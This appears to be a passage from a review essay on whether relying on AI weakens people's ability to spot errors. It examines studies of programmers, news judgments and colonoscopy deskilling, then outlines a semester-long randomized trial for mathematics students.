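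During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical one with AI ran into one. Some of these errors showed how the library works. For example, a programmer who calls one of its functions without the keyword "await" gets a warning that the function never ran. Fixing such errors is practice in debugging, and programmers with AI got much less of it because the assistant's code was correct.

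Mathematics students get fewer warnings of this kind. A student who drops a sign in a derivation does not notice the mistake until an answer key or a check reveals it. Working without AI may therefore give mathematics students less practice in finding errors than it gave these programmers, unless the course provides feedback.

Shen and Tamkin also grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or verify their code had the lowest average, 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. This is what Osano's argument predicts, but the groups are tiny, and people who found the library confusing probably asked for more checking.

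Nobody in this experiment lost a skill, since the library was new to everyone. The quiz came right after a session of about an hour, so the results don't establish whether the gap would have lasted or whether a few more days of work would have closed it.

### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for longer, over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

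People were 21% more accurate on average with the chatbot's help. Their accuracy on the new items right after the discussion was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the beginning of each session, before any help, did not change significantly.

These two results fit poorly with a fading skill. Someone who had become worse at spotting fakes should have done worse at the start of later sessions too. The drop may come from something about the end of a session, such as tiredness, boredom, or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict. Each person also judged only four new items per session, so the measurements were noisy.

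As Trattner points out, no group judged news for four weeks without AI, so the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of repeating the task. Rani and colleagues removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in a trial run, which left participants little chance to practise doubting it. Recognising a fake photograph is also a very different task from finding an invalid step in a proof.

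### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that a skill declined comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

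*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinicians began using AI in other procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

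Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so these percentages don't measure the share of cases the doctors caught, as detection rates for planted errors do. If the later patients were healthier, the doctors would have found adenomas in fewer of them, even with the same skill. The study had no comparison centres without AI, and the doctors may have saved their effort for procedures with AI.

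A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
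|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before. The experienced doctors' results may still have declined modestly, but probably not by as much as in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided work declined, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once people go back to working alone. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The less experienced ones did benefit, but an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. A few of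 them also did very few procedures in the last phase.

Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Both also concern a visual skill the doctors already had, not a subject they were still learning.

### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have measured how well students detect errors in advanced mathematics or science before and after sustained use of AI. The survey that linked frequent AI use to poorer judgement of physics solutions tested students only once. The table shows how the other studies fall short of this.

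| Study | Task | Unaided test before AI use | Comparison without AI | Unaided test after weeks or months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | No, the library was new | Yes, random | No |
| Rani and colleagues | Spotting fake news | Yes | No | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Finding adenomas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Finding polyps | Yes | No | Yes |

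A trial that could answer the question would follow students through at least a semester of a course such as differential equations. At the start, each student would judge a set of solutions, some correct and some with a planted error, without using AI. Half the solutions would cover first-year calculus, to measure whether an existing skill fades, and half would cover the new material, to measure whether a new skill develops. Researchers would then randomly assign tutorial groups to practise with an AI tutor, to practise without one, or to spend the time on something unrelated. All the students would judge new solutions of similar difficulty at the end of the semester and again some months later.

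The trial would need to count correct solutions that students reject as well as errors they catch. Gan and Gan recommend combining the two rates into a single score for telling right from wrong. Researchers convert each percentage into its position on a normal curve, then subtract the position for rejected correct solutions from the position for caught errors. If, in the invented example, the students who practised without AI rejected 30% of the correct solutions and the AI group rejected 20%, the students without AI would score 0.52 and the AI group 0.59. The 10-point advantage in detection would then reflect a greater tendency to reject solutions, not greater skill.

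The practice tutor would also have to make mistakes about as often as real AI tutors do, and some of the planted errors should appear in ordinary study material, without a request to check it. Otherwise the trial would measure only how well students check when told to.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, after a stricter warning. Supervised practice sessions would solve only part of this problem, because students would still use AI at home. The trial would therefore compare more AI use with less.

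The study would also have to be large. Fan, who proposes a similar study of unaided problem-solving, expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary courses, much smaller than in short experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 400 students in each group, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600. A good test at the start would reduce these numbers, but the study would need more students if it assigned whole tutorial groups instead of individuals.

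Universities that plan to introduce an AI tutor anyway could use a cheaper design that Gan and Gan suggest for workplaces. They would choose at random which sections get the tutor first and test every section each term until all have it. They could then compare students who have had the tutor for different lengths of time. But once the last section got the tutor, there would be no students without it to compare against, so the design couldn't show whether a loss of checking ability was permanent.
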